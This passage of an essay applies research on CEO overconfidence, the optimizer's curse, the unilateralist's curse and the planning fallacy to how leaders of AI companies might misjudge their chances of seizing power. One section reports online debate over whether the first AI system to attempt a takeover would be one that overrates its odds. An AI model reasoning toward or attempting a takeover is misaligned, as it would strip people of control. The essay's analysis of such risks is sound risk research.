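Chief executives might hold on to options for other reasons. They might have good news that the market hasn't heard yet. In that case, waiting should have paid off, but those who waited beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. They might enjoy risk, but that wouldn't explain why they bought more shares unless they actively sought risk. Delaying taxes also doesn't explain the purchases. Procrastination doesn't fit well either, since more than two thirds of those who held an option to its final year had made other trades in the two years before.

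Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) compared the final-year test with detailed personality assessments of chief executives. Those who held options to the end had traits associated with overconfidence, but also traits associated with lower ability, so the test may not measure overconfidence alone. The link between holding options to the end and investment remained after the researchers allowed for ability.

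If the tests capture a lasting trait, chief executives who change companies should tend to get the same result at both. *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, by Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, applied a version of the 67% test to 35 chief executives who had enough data at two firms. The test classed 57% of them as overconfident at one firm but not the other, compared with the roughly 50% that coin tosses would have produced. The sample is small, and the researchers had to estimate the options' terms from incomplete records, which would add some false switches. But the switches followed a pattern, with executives tending to keep their options at firms with plenty of cash and good growth prospects and to cash them in at weaker ones.

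The holdings have one advantage over the surveys, because a chief executive who waits is risking real money. But the choice to wait depends on the executive's belief about the odds, willingness to take risks, and view of the company's prospects, so we can't use it to work out what probability the executive believed and compare that with the true one.

### Whether overconfidence hurts performance

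*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard and colleagues, 2022) combined 199 studies and found that firms with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because those executives took more strategic risks. This suggests that overconfidence is not simply a defect.

The relationship depends heavily on national conditions, such as how well boards work and how strongly the law protects shareholders, according to *Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025), which combined 116 estimates from around the world. For founders, *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) drew on 62 studies and found that the effects of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision vary across the phases of starting and running a business.

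Combining studies also doesn't correct a flaw that many of them share. Option holding is the most common measure of chief executives' overconfidence, and if Bayat and colleagues are right, chief executives hold their options longer when the company is doing well. Some of the apparent benefit of overconfidence may therefore arise because good performance makes chief executives look overconfident.

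The effect of forecasting errors on performance also depends on how performance is measured. Bloom and colleagues simulated firms with the forecasting errors they had found in real ones. The simulated firms produced 4.7% more than firms that forecast rationally, but earned 14% less profit per unit of capital. Overconfident owners may also keep a business going by working too hard. Yang and colleagues calculated that the median owner in Utah expected to gain $3 from an extra hour of work. After they corrected for overestimation and the value of the owner's time, the extra hour lost the owner $70, which the firm's accounts would not show.

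An overconfident chief executive's forecasts can benefit shareholders and still be inaccurate. Suppose a project costs $10 million and brings in $40 million if it works, so it breaks even at a 25% chance of success. The true chance is 35%, which makes the project worth $4 million on average. A chief executive who estimates the chance correctly, but would lose their job after a failure, might refuse anything below 40% and turn the project down. An overconfident one with the same rule believes the chance is 60% and goes ahead. Shareholders gain on average from that decision, but the forecast is still wrong, because about 35 out of 100 such projects will succeed, rather than the 60 it implies.

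The same habit can also lose money. If the true probability is 20% and the chief again adds 25 points, the estimate of 45% is high enough for the project to go ahead, and the company loses $2 million on average. Whether overconfidence makes money overall depends on how many good and bad projects caution would have stopped. In business, a chief executive who is too cautious about protecting their own position may cost shareholders money, so a bias that overrides this caution can help shareholders. But the caution that keeps a leader from trying to seize power protects everyone else.

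## Why those who act tend to be those who overestimate

Even if would-be founders judged their chances correctly on average, those who went ahead would still tend to be the ones who overestimated, because the pessimistic ones would not start.

Suppose ten people are each thinking of running a stall at a fair. Each has a 40% chance of making a profit, but five of them put it at 30% and five at 50%, so the average estimate is exactly right. If only those who put their chance at 45% or more go ahead, all five people who run a stall will have overestimated by 10 points. Similarly, the heads of AI companies might judge their odds of seizing power well on average, but the one who attempted it could still have badly overestimated them.

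### Choosing the option that looks best

Selection also affects a single person who compares several options. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and often for both reasons.

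The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple case in which three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the unit is $1 million, the highest of the three estimates averages $850,000, so whoever picks that option expects, on average, to gain $850,000 from an option that is worth nothing.

The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the rest. It averages 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced earlier figures that were too low.

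The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average value of similar options. If the true values of those options vary about as much as the estimates err, an estimate $2 million above the average should come down to $1 million above it. A leader comparing ways to take power could not easily do this, because nobody knows how well such plans usually turn out.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, reached a similar result for people who disagree because they start from different beliefs. Suppose a town has two sites for a café, each with a 50% chance of success, and each person is equally likely to rate each site at 40% or 60%. Three quarters of people would rate at least one site at 60% and choose it. The other quarter would underestimate the site they choose, and the average estimate for the chosen sites would be 55%. With four sites, 15 people in 16 would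 overestimate.

People who choose this way also tend to think they will do better than others. If Anna prefers the harbour and Ben prefers the station, each will think the other picked the worse site. Van den Steen derives two more habits from the same process: people credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events. Anna thought the harbour was a good site, so if her café fails she will naturally look for some other cause.

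Smith and Winkler's decision-maker can correct for error in the estimates, but Van den Steen's people see no need to, because each thinks their own beliefs are right. A leader whose confidence rests on an unusual view of what AI can do would see no need to either.

Both arguments are about choosing between courses of action, and a leader can also choose to carry on as before. The head of a successful company has a fairly good idea of what that would be like. The estimate for a seizure attempt would be much less reliable, so a large error could make the attempt look better even if it is the worse option. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, says that people can be right on average and still be too confident about what they choose to do, and traces the point to a 1984 article by Harrison and March.

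### Contests that people choose to enter

Founders usually compete with others who have also chosen to enter the market. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this in 1999 with a laboratory game in which players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of successful firms. Players who stayed out neither won nor lost money. The successful entrants shared $50, with higher-ranked entrants getting more, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more players entered than the market had room for, the losses cancelled out the winnings and the entrants as a group made nothing.

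Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill determined it in others. Players knew which rule applied before they decided whether to enter, and more entered when skill counted. Most players forecast without bias how many others would enter, so they had not overlooked the competition. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that players overrated their own skill relative to the other entrants.

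When recruiting for some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people that skill would affect their earnings. The difference between skill and chance rounds was larger in those sessions. Someone who volunteers for a trivia contest is probably better than average at trivia, but so are the other volunteers. Camerer and Lovallo used the term "reference-group neglect" for the failure to account for this. A leader considering a seizure of power could make the same mistake about the people who might resist it, since senior soldiers and officials also reached their positions by doing better than most of their competitors.

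Other research suggests that people avoid contests that look hard. Daylian Cain, Don Moore and Uriel Haran gave 160 people an easy quiz and a difficult one, then let them choose which score to enter in a competition. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* reports that only 53 chose the difficult quiz, even though half the participants were offered a larger prize for it ($90 rather than $45). As in the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, people thought they were better than others at the easy task but not at the hard one. Most people would probably also doubt that they could outdo the opponents of a seizure of power, but a leader who thinks AI has made the task easy might doubt it less.

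### Failure without bias

Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, dispute that Camerer and Lovallo's result shows overconfidence. All players have the same prospects when chance decides the ranking, but when skill decides it, players who think they are good have a reason to enter. In a market with few places, this can raise the number of entrants even if nobody's judgement is biased. The objection is weaker against the result for volunteers, since being good at trivia is less of an advantage among people who volunteered because they are good at it.

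Hogarth and Karelaia also built a model to show how founders can fail often without being overconfident as a group. A founder succeeds if her skill is above a certain level, but she can only estimate it imperfectly. The estimates are right on average across all potential founders. Their quality is the correlation between estimated and actual skill, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. Each potential founder takes this quality into account and enters the market if she expects to gain.

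For each set of conditions, Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 groups of 100 potential founders. These are some of their results for a tough market, in which only the most skilled 16% can succeed. The last row is in standard deviations of skill.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential founders who enter | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Entrants who fail | 50% | 38% | 8% |
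| Entrants who overestimate their skill | 99% | 93% | 67% |
| Entrants' average overestimate | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In every case, half of all potential founders overestimated their skill, but most of those who entered came from that half. Even the successful founders tended to overestimate. With a correlation of 0.5, they did so by 0.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.1 for those who failed. A survey of founders in such a market would find overconfidence in almost all of them, because it would leave out the people who had decided not to enter.

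The effect persisted even when the potential founders were underconfident. When they underrated their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, again with a correlation of 0.5, hardly any of them entered the tough market. Of those who did, 22% failed and 81% had overestimated their skill. But in an easier market, where 69% of potential founders were skilled enough to succeed, the successful entrants slightly underestimated themselves. Similarly, Dinlersoz and Ma found in tax records that applicants who expected to hire, and did, had typically forecast too few employees.

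So neither a high failure rate nor overestimation among people already in business proves that founders in general are biased. The model doesn't fully explain the survey evidence, however, because its founders discount their estimates before acting on them. With a correlation of 0.5, a founder who rates herself 2.2 standard deviations above average treats 1.1 as her likely skill. If real founders discounted like this when stating their odds, they would be about right on average. But the Finnish and American founders whose survival forecasts Hyytinen and colleagues checked were too optimistic, so either they didn't discount enough or their estimates were biased to begin with.

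In the simulations, entrants overestimated most when their information was poorest, and a leader considering something unprecedented would have very poor information. But when the correlation was 0.3, only 1 in 1,000 potential founders entered the tough market, because founders who know their estimates are unreliable act only if the estimate is extremely favourable. A leader with such poor information is therefore more dangerous if they trust it, since one who understood how little anyone could know about the odds would be unlikely to make an attempt.

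Founders can also allow for their rivals' optimism. *Belief Dispersion and Entrepreneurial Entry* (Gans, 2026) models founders who know only the range of views that rivals might hold about an opportunity. A founder enters only if her conviction is strong enough to outweigh the optimism she expects from rivals. Depending on her conviction and the cost of entry, she might enter however much views differ, never enter, or enter only when disagreement is moderate. Evidence that only she can see strengthens her reason to enter, but the benefit of public evidence is partly offset because it encourages rivals too.

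Gans's founders avoid the mistake that Camerer and Lovallo describe, since they remember that others are also choosing whether to enter. In a market, a rival's entry mainly reduces the profit. A leader who foresees a rival's attempt might hold back because of it, but might instead act first for fear of living under a rival who succeeded.

### When any one of several people can act

In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before then, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how, when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether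 it happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate a bad idea enough to go ahead.

If each person independently has a probability *p* of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose true value is below zero by one standard deviation of people's errors in estimating it. One person has a 16% chance of judging the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

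The same arithmetic applies to leaders who could attempt to seize power. Suppose each has a true 5% chance of success and acts if they believe their chance is at least 20%. The threshold depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Measuring errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, keeps them from pushing a probability below 0% or above 100%. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of −2.94, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of −1.39.

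If each leader's error in log-odds follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of leaders will put the chance between 2% and 12%. A leader acts only if he or she overestimates by at least about 1.56 standard deviations, which has a probability of 6%. The probability that none of five leaders acts is 0.94^5, or about 74%, so the probability that at least one acts is about 26%. With ten leaders, it is 46%. Half of those who act will put their chance at 26% or more, about five times the true figure.

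These leaders do not tend to overestimate their chances. If they did, and the typical leader believed the chance of success was 10%, each would have a 21% chance of acting, and there would be a 69% chance that at least one of five acted. So even a modest upward bias greatly increases the danger from scattered errors.

More plans or occasions can have the same effect as more leaders. A leader who considers three plans, with an independent error for each, has a 17% chance of finding one that seems good enough. For a leader who reconsiders the idea on ten occasions, with an independent error each time, the chance of acting at least once is the same as the chance that at least one of the ten leaders acts. In practice, one person's errors on different occasions would be closely related, so the increase would be smaller.

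### Shared errors and shared information

Leaders' errors would probably be related too, because leaders read the same research and know many of the same people. In the second row of this table, half of the variance in each leader's error comes from a source that affects all of them.

| | One leader acts | At least one of five acts | At least one of ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 6% | 26% | 46% |
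| Half of the variance shared | 6% | 19% | 28% |
| Identical errors | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Shared errors make it less likely that any leader acts, but if one does, others are more likely to be ready to act too. If ten leaders make identical errors, either all ten think the attempt worthwhile or none does.

Sharing information would help far more if the leaders' errors were independent. If five leaders with independent errors averaged their estimates in log-odds and acted only on the result, the probability of a mistaken attempt would be about 1 in 4,000, compared with 26% when each decides alone. If half of the variance in their errors were shared, the probability would be about 2%, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a related point with a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, so we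 learn little more from their agreement than from the guru's opinion alone.

A leader planning an illegal act could not consult rival leaders or the company's own forecasters. That would leave mostly a few close associates, who may well have formed their views from the same sources as the leader.

### What other people's restraint reveals

Someone who cannot consult the others can still learn from their not having acted. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, because one person's decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of their examples, someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people, at least 1.

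*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Each privately forms an impression of whether publishing would be good, and all are equally likely to be right. If everyone followed their own impression, a researcher who favoured publishing and saw nobody else publish could infer that all the others were against it. With five researchers, each right 75% of the time, and even odds beforehand that publishing is good, the chance that it is good would then be under 4%.

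But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, nobody can tell from the silence what the others thought. The essay finds a balance in which people with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. With 15 researchers who want to be at least 50% sure before publishing, each one with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. By the essay's formulas, the group would then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with about 99% if each researcher simply followed their own impression.

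People don't seem to be this careful. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some of them with elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants often acted alone on information that only slightly favoured acting, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more cautious when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The heads of leading AI companies would be in that situation. However, everyone who could act in these experiments had the same goal, and someone who wants power for themselves may care less about the blame.

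That difference also affects the remedies. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all, and they suggest deferring to a majority vote or to existing laws. A leader prepared to seize power illegitimately has already rejected both. But the calculation with five or ten leaders doesn't depend on good motives. It assumes only that the leaders make separate errors and that each acts if their estimate passes a threshold. In that respect it is closer to the winner's curse, in which each bidder at an auction wants the prize for themselves and the one who most overestimates its value tends to win and pay too much.

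A selfish leader would still have reason to ask why nobody else had tried to seize power, but the answer may be little help in judging the odds. Others may have held back because they thought it was wrong, or because their companies had weaker AI. The leader might even find their restraint encouraging. In Gans's model, founders who can wait become more willing to enter when their rivals don't, because they infer that those rivals are less optimistic than feared. That may be sensible for a founder worried about competition, but a leader who reasoned the same way could mistake other people's doubts about the plan for a lack of competition.

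### The same argument about AI systems

People in online discussions of AI risk have asked whether the first AI system to attempt a takeover would be one that overrates its chances. One contributor imagined a world with steady progress and many advanced systems of similar ability, which would differ in how well they judged their own abilities. While none of them could yet take over the world, one might wrongly conclude that it could, and try before a rival with different goals did. The contributor put the chance of something like this at over 10%.

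Another contributor replied that training would favour well-calibrated systems. A system that often misjudged its chances would do badly at tasks such as trading shares, and developers would be less likely to keep it. It also seemed unlikely that such an intelligent system would make so large a mistake. As with human leaders, much would depend on how many systems were in a position to try to seize power, whether five or five hundred.

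The first contributor had already accepted that AI systems would be well calibrated about things that are easy to test, but doubted that this would extend to new kinds of conflict with people. Practice at predicting share prices might not help a system much in predicting how an army would respond to an attempted takeover. In a separate discussion, someone suggested that if companies were good at blocking early attempts, the first to get through might come from a system capable enough to succeed. In that case, the first serious attempt would not necessarily be a miscalculation.

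The reply about training is weaker for human leaders. A developer can test an AI system on thousands of forecasts and change it if the forecasts are poor, but nobody trains a chief executive that way. Even people who regularly see how their forecasts turn out can remain badly calibrated, as the finance chiefs who predicted the stock market did. The doubt about new situations applies just as much to people. A leader might forecast sales or research progress very well but have no practice judging whether soldiers and officials would obey.

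## Why plans for new kinds of venture look better than they are

Someone making a kind of decision for the first time has little except the plan to base a forecast on. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people forecast this way even when they have better evidence. The two psychologists distinguished the details of the case at hand from the record of similar cases. A publisher guessing how a new novel will sell, for example, can consider its author and plot, or look up how similar novels usually sell. People rely mainly on the details, even when these are scanty and unreliable.

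This habit leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast a project's time, cost or success close to the best case, even when the planner knows that similar projects went worse. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of scientists and writers, who keep underestimating how long their work will take even after years of missing their own schedules.

### The inside view

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course about judgement and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to complete a draft for the education ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculums, how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and thought this team was slightly below average.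 Nobody disputed the figures or acted on them, and the team finished some eight years later. The story comes from a 1993 paper quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.

The expert already knew about the other teams but, as Collins points out in *The outside view*, had still written down an estimate much like everyone else's. The inside view had come to mind first, and the expert considered the outside view, here the record of the other teams, only when asked directly. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the close match between the expert's figures and the result was "surely a fluke". He would expect a well-chosen comparison to give only a rough idea of the outcome, but even a rough idea would have shown that two years was far too short.

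In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced overoptimistic forecasts to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. They argued that the same tendency makes people too cautious about risk, because people who consider one gamble at a time overlook how gains and losses across many gambles partly cancel out. A company with a hundred small projects can reasonably take chances on each of them. A leader who attempts to seize power has no other attempts to offset a failure, so caution about the stakes would be sensible, but an overoptimistic forecast would still be a mistake.

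### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best guess of when they would hand in their thesis, along with the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

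| Forecast | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

On average the students took 55.5 days, about a week longer than their worst-case forecast. This understates the average, because it leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. But students who predicted longer times usually took longer (the correlation was 0.77), so their forecasts were much more informative than the founders' survival forecasts that Hyytinen and colleagues checked.

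In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. The participants talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about how earlier work had gone. When they did explain past delays, they blamed temporary outside events, so they saw no reason to expect another. The optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the current task. People predicting when somebody else would finish tended to guess too late.

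*Backward planning* reviews studies by other researchers that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and office tasks. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they had said that they usually finished one day before a deadline.

In experiments for a thesis, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of a task estimated more accurately how long it would take, and concluded that people do take earlier performance into account. Someone planning something that nobody has done has no earlier performance to draw on.

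These studies measured time, and students who finished their theses late still finished them. Lateness matters more when a project must be finished before money runs out or opponents respond. If the students' own best guesses had been strict deadlines, about 70% of them would have failed. An attempt to seize power would probably fail if it took 60% longer than planned, as the theses did, so planners who underestimate how long it will take also overestimate their chance of success.

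### Seven steps at 90%

Kahneman and Tversky explained much of the error with an example about construction. A building opens on schedule only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high, and people intuitively underestimate it. Planners who add a margin for delays usually make it too small, because they start from the original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

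Suppose a plan has seven steps, all of which must succeed, and the planner gives each a 90% chance. If the steps are independent, the plan has a 48% chance of succeeding (0.9^7). A planner who notices that every step looks likely, but never multiplies the chances, may feel much surer than that.

Now suppose the planner is also somewhat too hopeful about each step, and each one's true chance of success is 75%. The chance that all seven succeed is then 0.75^7, or 13%. Overrating each step by a fifth makes the estimate for the whole plan more than three and a half times too high. If the planner had put the whole plan at 90% from the general impression, the estimate would be nearly seven times too high.

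Planning in more detail can make this worse. Buehler and colleagues drew on research suggesting that people plan by building a story in which each event leads naturally to the next. Details make the story easier to picture, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that it will happen. But each added detail is one more thing that could turn out differently. For example, a friend is more likely to visit this weekend than to visit on Saturday afternoon with the children, though the second visit is easier to imagine. Failure is harder to picture because it could come from many causes, each unlikely on its own.

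The *Planning Fallacy* essay also describes an experiment with Christmas shoppers that isolates the effect of detail. One group described exactly where, when and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who simply gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts more optimistic without making the shoppers finish earlier. Detailed planning can improve a project's real prospects if it uncovers a problem in time to fix it.

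The figure of 48% holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one doesn't change the odds of the others. Steps often depend on the same thing. Suppose all seven depend on a new material that has an even chance of working as hoped, and each step has a 99% chance of success if it does and an 81% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all seven succeed rises to 58%. If the steps always succeed or fail together, that chance is 90%. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 30%, because the seven 10% chances of failure add up to 70%.

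A plan that relies on AI at every step would resemble the plan that relies on one material. If each of the seven separate figures were right, multiplying them would make the chance of success look too low. But a planner who overrates what the AI can do will overrate every step that depends on it, and checking one step against another won't reveal the mistake.

Sceptics can also misuse the arithmetic. Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into more and more steps and giving each a 90% chance, even if some steps are nearly certain once the earlier ones have succeeded. Plans also have fallbacks. If these rescue half of all failures, each step's chance rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance that a seven-step plan works rises from 48% to 70%. The calculation is most useful as a check on someone who says that a long plan is 90% likely to work without considering how the steps combine.

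### What happens when the technology is new

The planning fallacy also affects familiar kinds of work, such as writing a thesis. The best evidence on whether novelty makes it worse comes from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. It covered 44 plants that chemical, oil and mineral companies had built in North America, most of which used some technology that no commercial plant had used before. For 40 of the plants, the researchers could compare cost estimates with the final cost.

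Estimates made during research and development averaged 49% of what the plants eventually cost. They improved as work went on, and the latest averaged 93%. Engineers commonly assumed that an early estimate could be wrong by 40% in either direction, but nearly all of these errors were underestimates.

Companies tended to blame bad luck, so Merrow and colleagues calculated how much of the shortfall came from unexpected inflation, new regulations, changes to what the plant would produce, strikes, bad weather and similar events. These accounted for only about a quarter of it. The 49% excludes them, because the researchers removed them from the figures before looking for other causes.

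The share of a plant's estimated cost that came from commercially unproven steps was one of the best predictors of the remaining error. With other factors held constant, each additional 10% of cost in unproven steps lowered the ratio of estimated to actual cost by nearly three percentage points. For example, if a plant uses only proven technology and its $90 million estimate covers 90% of the actual cost, it will cost $100 million. An otherwise identical plant with the same estimate but half its estimated cost in unproven steps will cost about $120 million, because the estimate will cover only about 75% of the actual cost.

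Estimates also fell further below the final cost when a plant had more linked steps, as the seven-step calculation would suggest, and when engineers had not yet worked out its site and design in detail. Missing detail widened the gap more when the process was still in research and development. These factors and a few related ones explained 83% of the variation in the ratio.

Many of the plants also produced less than they were designed to. Of the 43 with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their designed output in the second half of their first year, and nearly a quarter reached no more than 50%. New technology was again among the main reasons, along with the need to process solids, which are harder to handle than liquids and gases.

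The sample covers only plants that companies finished, so it probably leaves out some of the worst forecasts. It is also fairly small, and its 106 estimates often include several from the same plant. But RAND had found a similar pattern elsewhere. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) listed the level of innovation among the main sources of error in every type of system it examined.

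Merrow (2024) returned to the subject in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, using records of almost 1,300 innovative projects collected by the consultancy that Merrow heads. Each new step in a process added an average of 3.1% to the cost overrun. For each new step, companies raised their reserve for surprises by only 0.3%, about a tenth of what they needed.

Novelty didn't make every forecast worse. Merrow found no link between new technology and missed schedules, and attributed this to companies giving innovative projects high priority and plenty of money. The head of a rich company might likewise keep an unusual plan on schedule by spending enough, though money can't solve every problem.

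About half of these projects only combined proven steps in a new way. Teams often didn't regard this as innovation, but each new combination added 2.7% to the overrun and reduced early output by nearly 5% of the plant's capacity. A leader who had seen each part of a plan work separately could make the same mistake about the whole plan.

### Planners who think their project is unique

Large public projects go over budget even when the technology is familiar. According to Collins, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects at Oxford, found that costs typically exceeded forecasts by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) thinks this is partly due to uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's project as more unusual than it is. A lack of precedents can't explain the overruns, since people have built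 thousands of roads and railways.

When California began its first high-speed railway, other places had already built dozens. Flyvbjerg uses this case to distinguish projects new to the people running them from projects new to the world, which he believes are rare. A manager who confuses the two will see nothing to learn from other people's records. New technology encourages this mistake, and Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) suggests that unusual designs do too, by leading managers to think that everything else about the project is unusual.

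*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether believing a project is unique does harm. Among 219 projects, those that people saw as more unique tended to perform worse. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 1,300 computing projects, found no correlation between how unique a project seemed and how unique it was. That makes it less likely that the projects in the first study did worse simply because unusual projects are harder. The correlation still doesn't show that the belief caused the poor results, because managers of a project in trouble may start calling it unique to excuse the trouble.

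Flyvbjerg blames the belief that a project is new for plans that prove too optimistic, while RAND blames real novelty. Both could be right if real novelty adds problems that nobody foresees, and the belief in it leads planners to ignore problems that other people have already met. Kahneman and Tversky had expected the second effect. They wrote that people neglect past cases more when anything makes a problem seem unique, including close knowledge of it or intense involvement in it. A leader who had spent years building an AI system would have both.

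Planners of a new kind of venture can avoid this error. NASA's engineers first estimated that the Apollo programme to land people on the moon would cost $10 billion. Flyvbjerg describes how the agency's leaders objected that the engineers had assumed everything would work. The engineers raised the figure to $13 billion, the leaders raised it again to $20 billion, and Apollo came in on budget. The leaders also rejected the idea that Apollo was too exceptional for ordinary experience to apply. They had recognised the likely direction of the error and corrected for it, although the result doesn't prove that their forecast was good, because a generous budget is easier to keep to than a tight one.

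Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are almost unique, such as predicting in the 1970s when someone would find a cure for leukaemia. An attempt to seize power with AI is closer to that than to building a railway. But a leader who knows that nobody has done this before could still wrongly conclude that no past case is relevant.

### Honest error or salesmanship

Planners may also knowingly overstate their odds. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and believes it is especially common in very large projects, where low estimated costs and high estimated benefits win funding. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

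In 2003 Flyvbjerg debated with Kahneman and Lovallo in *Harvard Business Review* whether overruns come from honest error or misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg argued that experts would have learned from honest errors, so overruns had gone on too long to be innocent. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn so readily. After further discussion, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both explanations are right, and that honest error dominates when little is at stake but misrepresentation becomes more important as the stakes and political pressure rise.

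Overruns can't show whether planners lied or made an honest mistake, since either can put the same low number in a budget. Experiments can, if they change what people think about without changing what they stand to gain. The shoppers who made detailed plans had no more reason to deceive anyone than the other shoppers did, yet their forecasts were more optimistic. Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by having people connect past experience with the task ahead, which would not stop someone who was lying. Kahneman and Tversky add that people often underestimate time or cost even when they are penalized for it.

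Other findings suggest that motive plays a part. The business owners in Bloom and colleagues' trials lost most of their average optimism when an accurate forecast could earn them $400. A reader comment on LessWrong's *Planning Fallacy* quotes a Wikipedia passage saying that one experiment found no optimistic bias when people made their predictions anonymously. This is a second-hand report of a single experiment, but if the finding holds, some optimism that seems private is meant for other people. Forecasters cite misrepresentation, but not optimism, as a cause of inaccurate forecasts, although they could hardly report a bias they were unaware of.

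With new technology, it is harder to tell whether planners misjudge the risk or deliberately understate it. Merrow, who has decades of experience in the industry, thinks that project teams understand the extra risk and that company politics keeps the reserves small. But teams that honestly underrated the risk would set the same small reserves. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that even presenting a project as new is partly a deliberate choice, because new things attract support.

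Whether a leader tries to seize power depends on what the leader believes, so exaggeration aimed at other people would matter only if the leader came to believe it too. But anyone who hopes to benefit from the attempt, or is afraid to disappoint the leader, has a reason to exaggerate to the leader about what they can deliver. The leader might then weigh these reports honestly and still greatly overestimate the chances of success.

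Having power may add to the error. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg cites, people whom researchers made to feel powerful were more likely than others to underestimate how long a task would take. Feeling powerful briefly in a laboratory is very different from running a company for years, but the result gives no reason to expect powerful people to be more realistic.

### Hard tasks and untried ones

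Moore and Healy proposed that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks because they rely on earlier expectations when the evidence is poor. The evidence about a venture that nobody has tried is very poor.

Suppose a company head is used to seeing 70% of projects succeed and is considering a venture whose true chance is 10%. If the evidence about the venture points to 10% and is good enough to get three quarters of the weight, with past experience getting the rest, the estimate will be ¼ × 70% + ¾ × 10% = 25%. If the evidence still points to 10% but is poorer and gets only half the weight, the estimate will be 40%. The poorer evidence doubles the overestimate from 15 points to 30, even though the company head is no vainer.

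The error can also produce underestimates. Someone who expects only 2% of unprecedented schemes to work, and gives the evidence half the weight, will put the same venture at 6%. On this account, novelty makes people's estimates depend more on their initial expectations. It leads to overestimates when people carry over their expectations from easier work, as a successful executive might naturally do.

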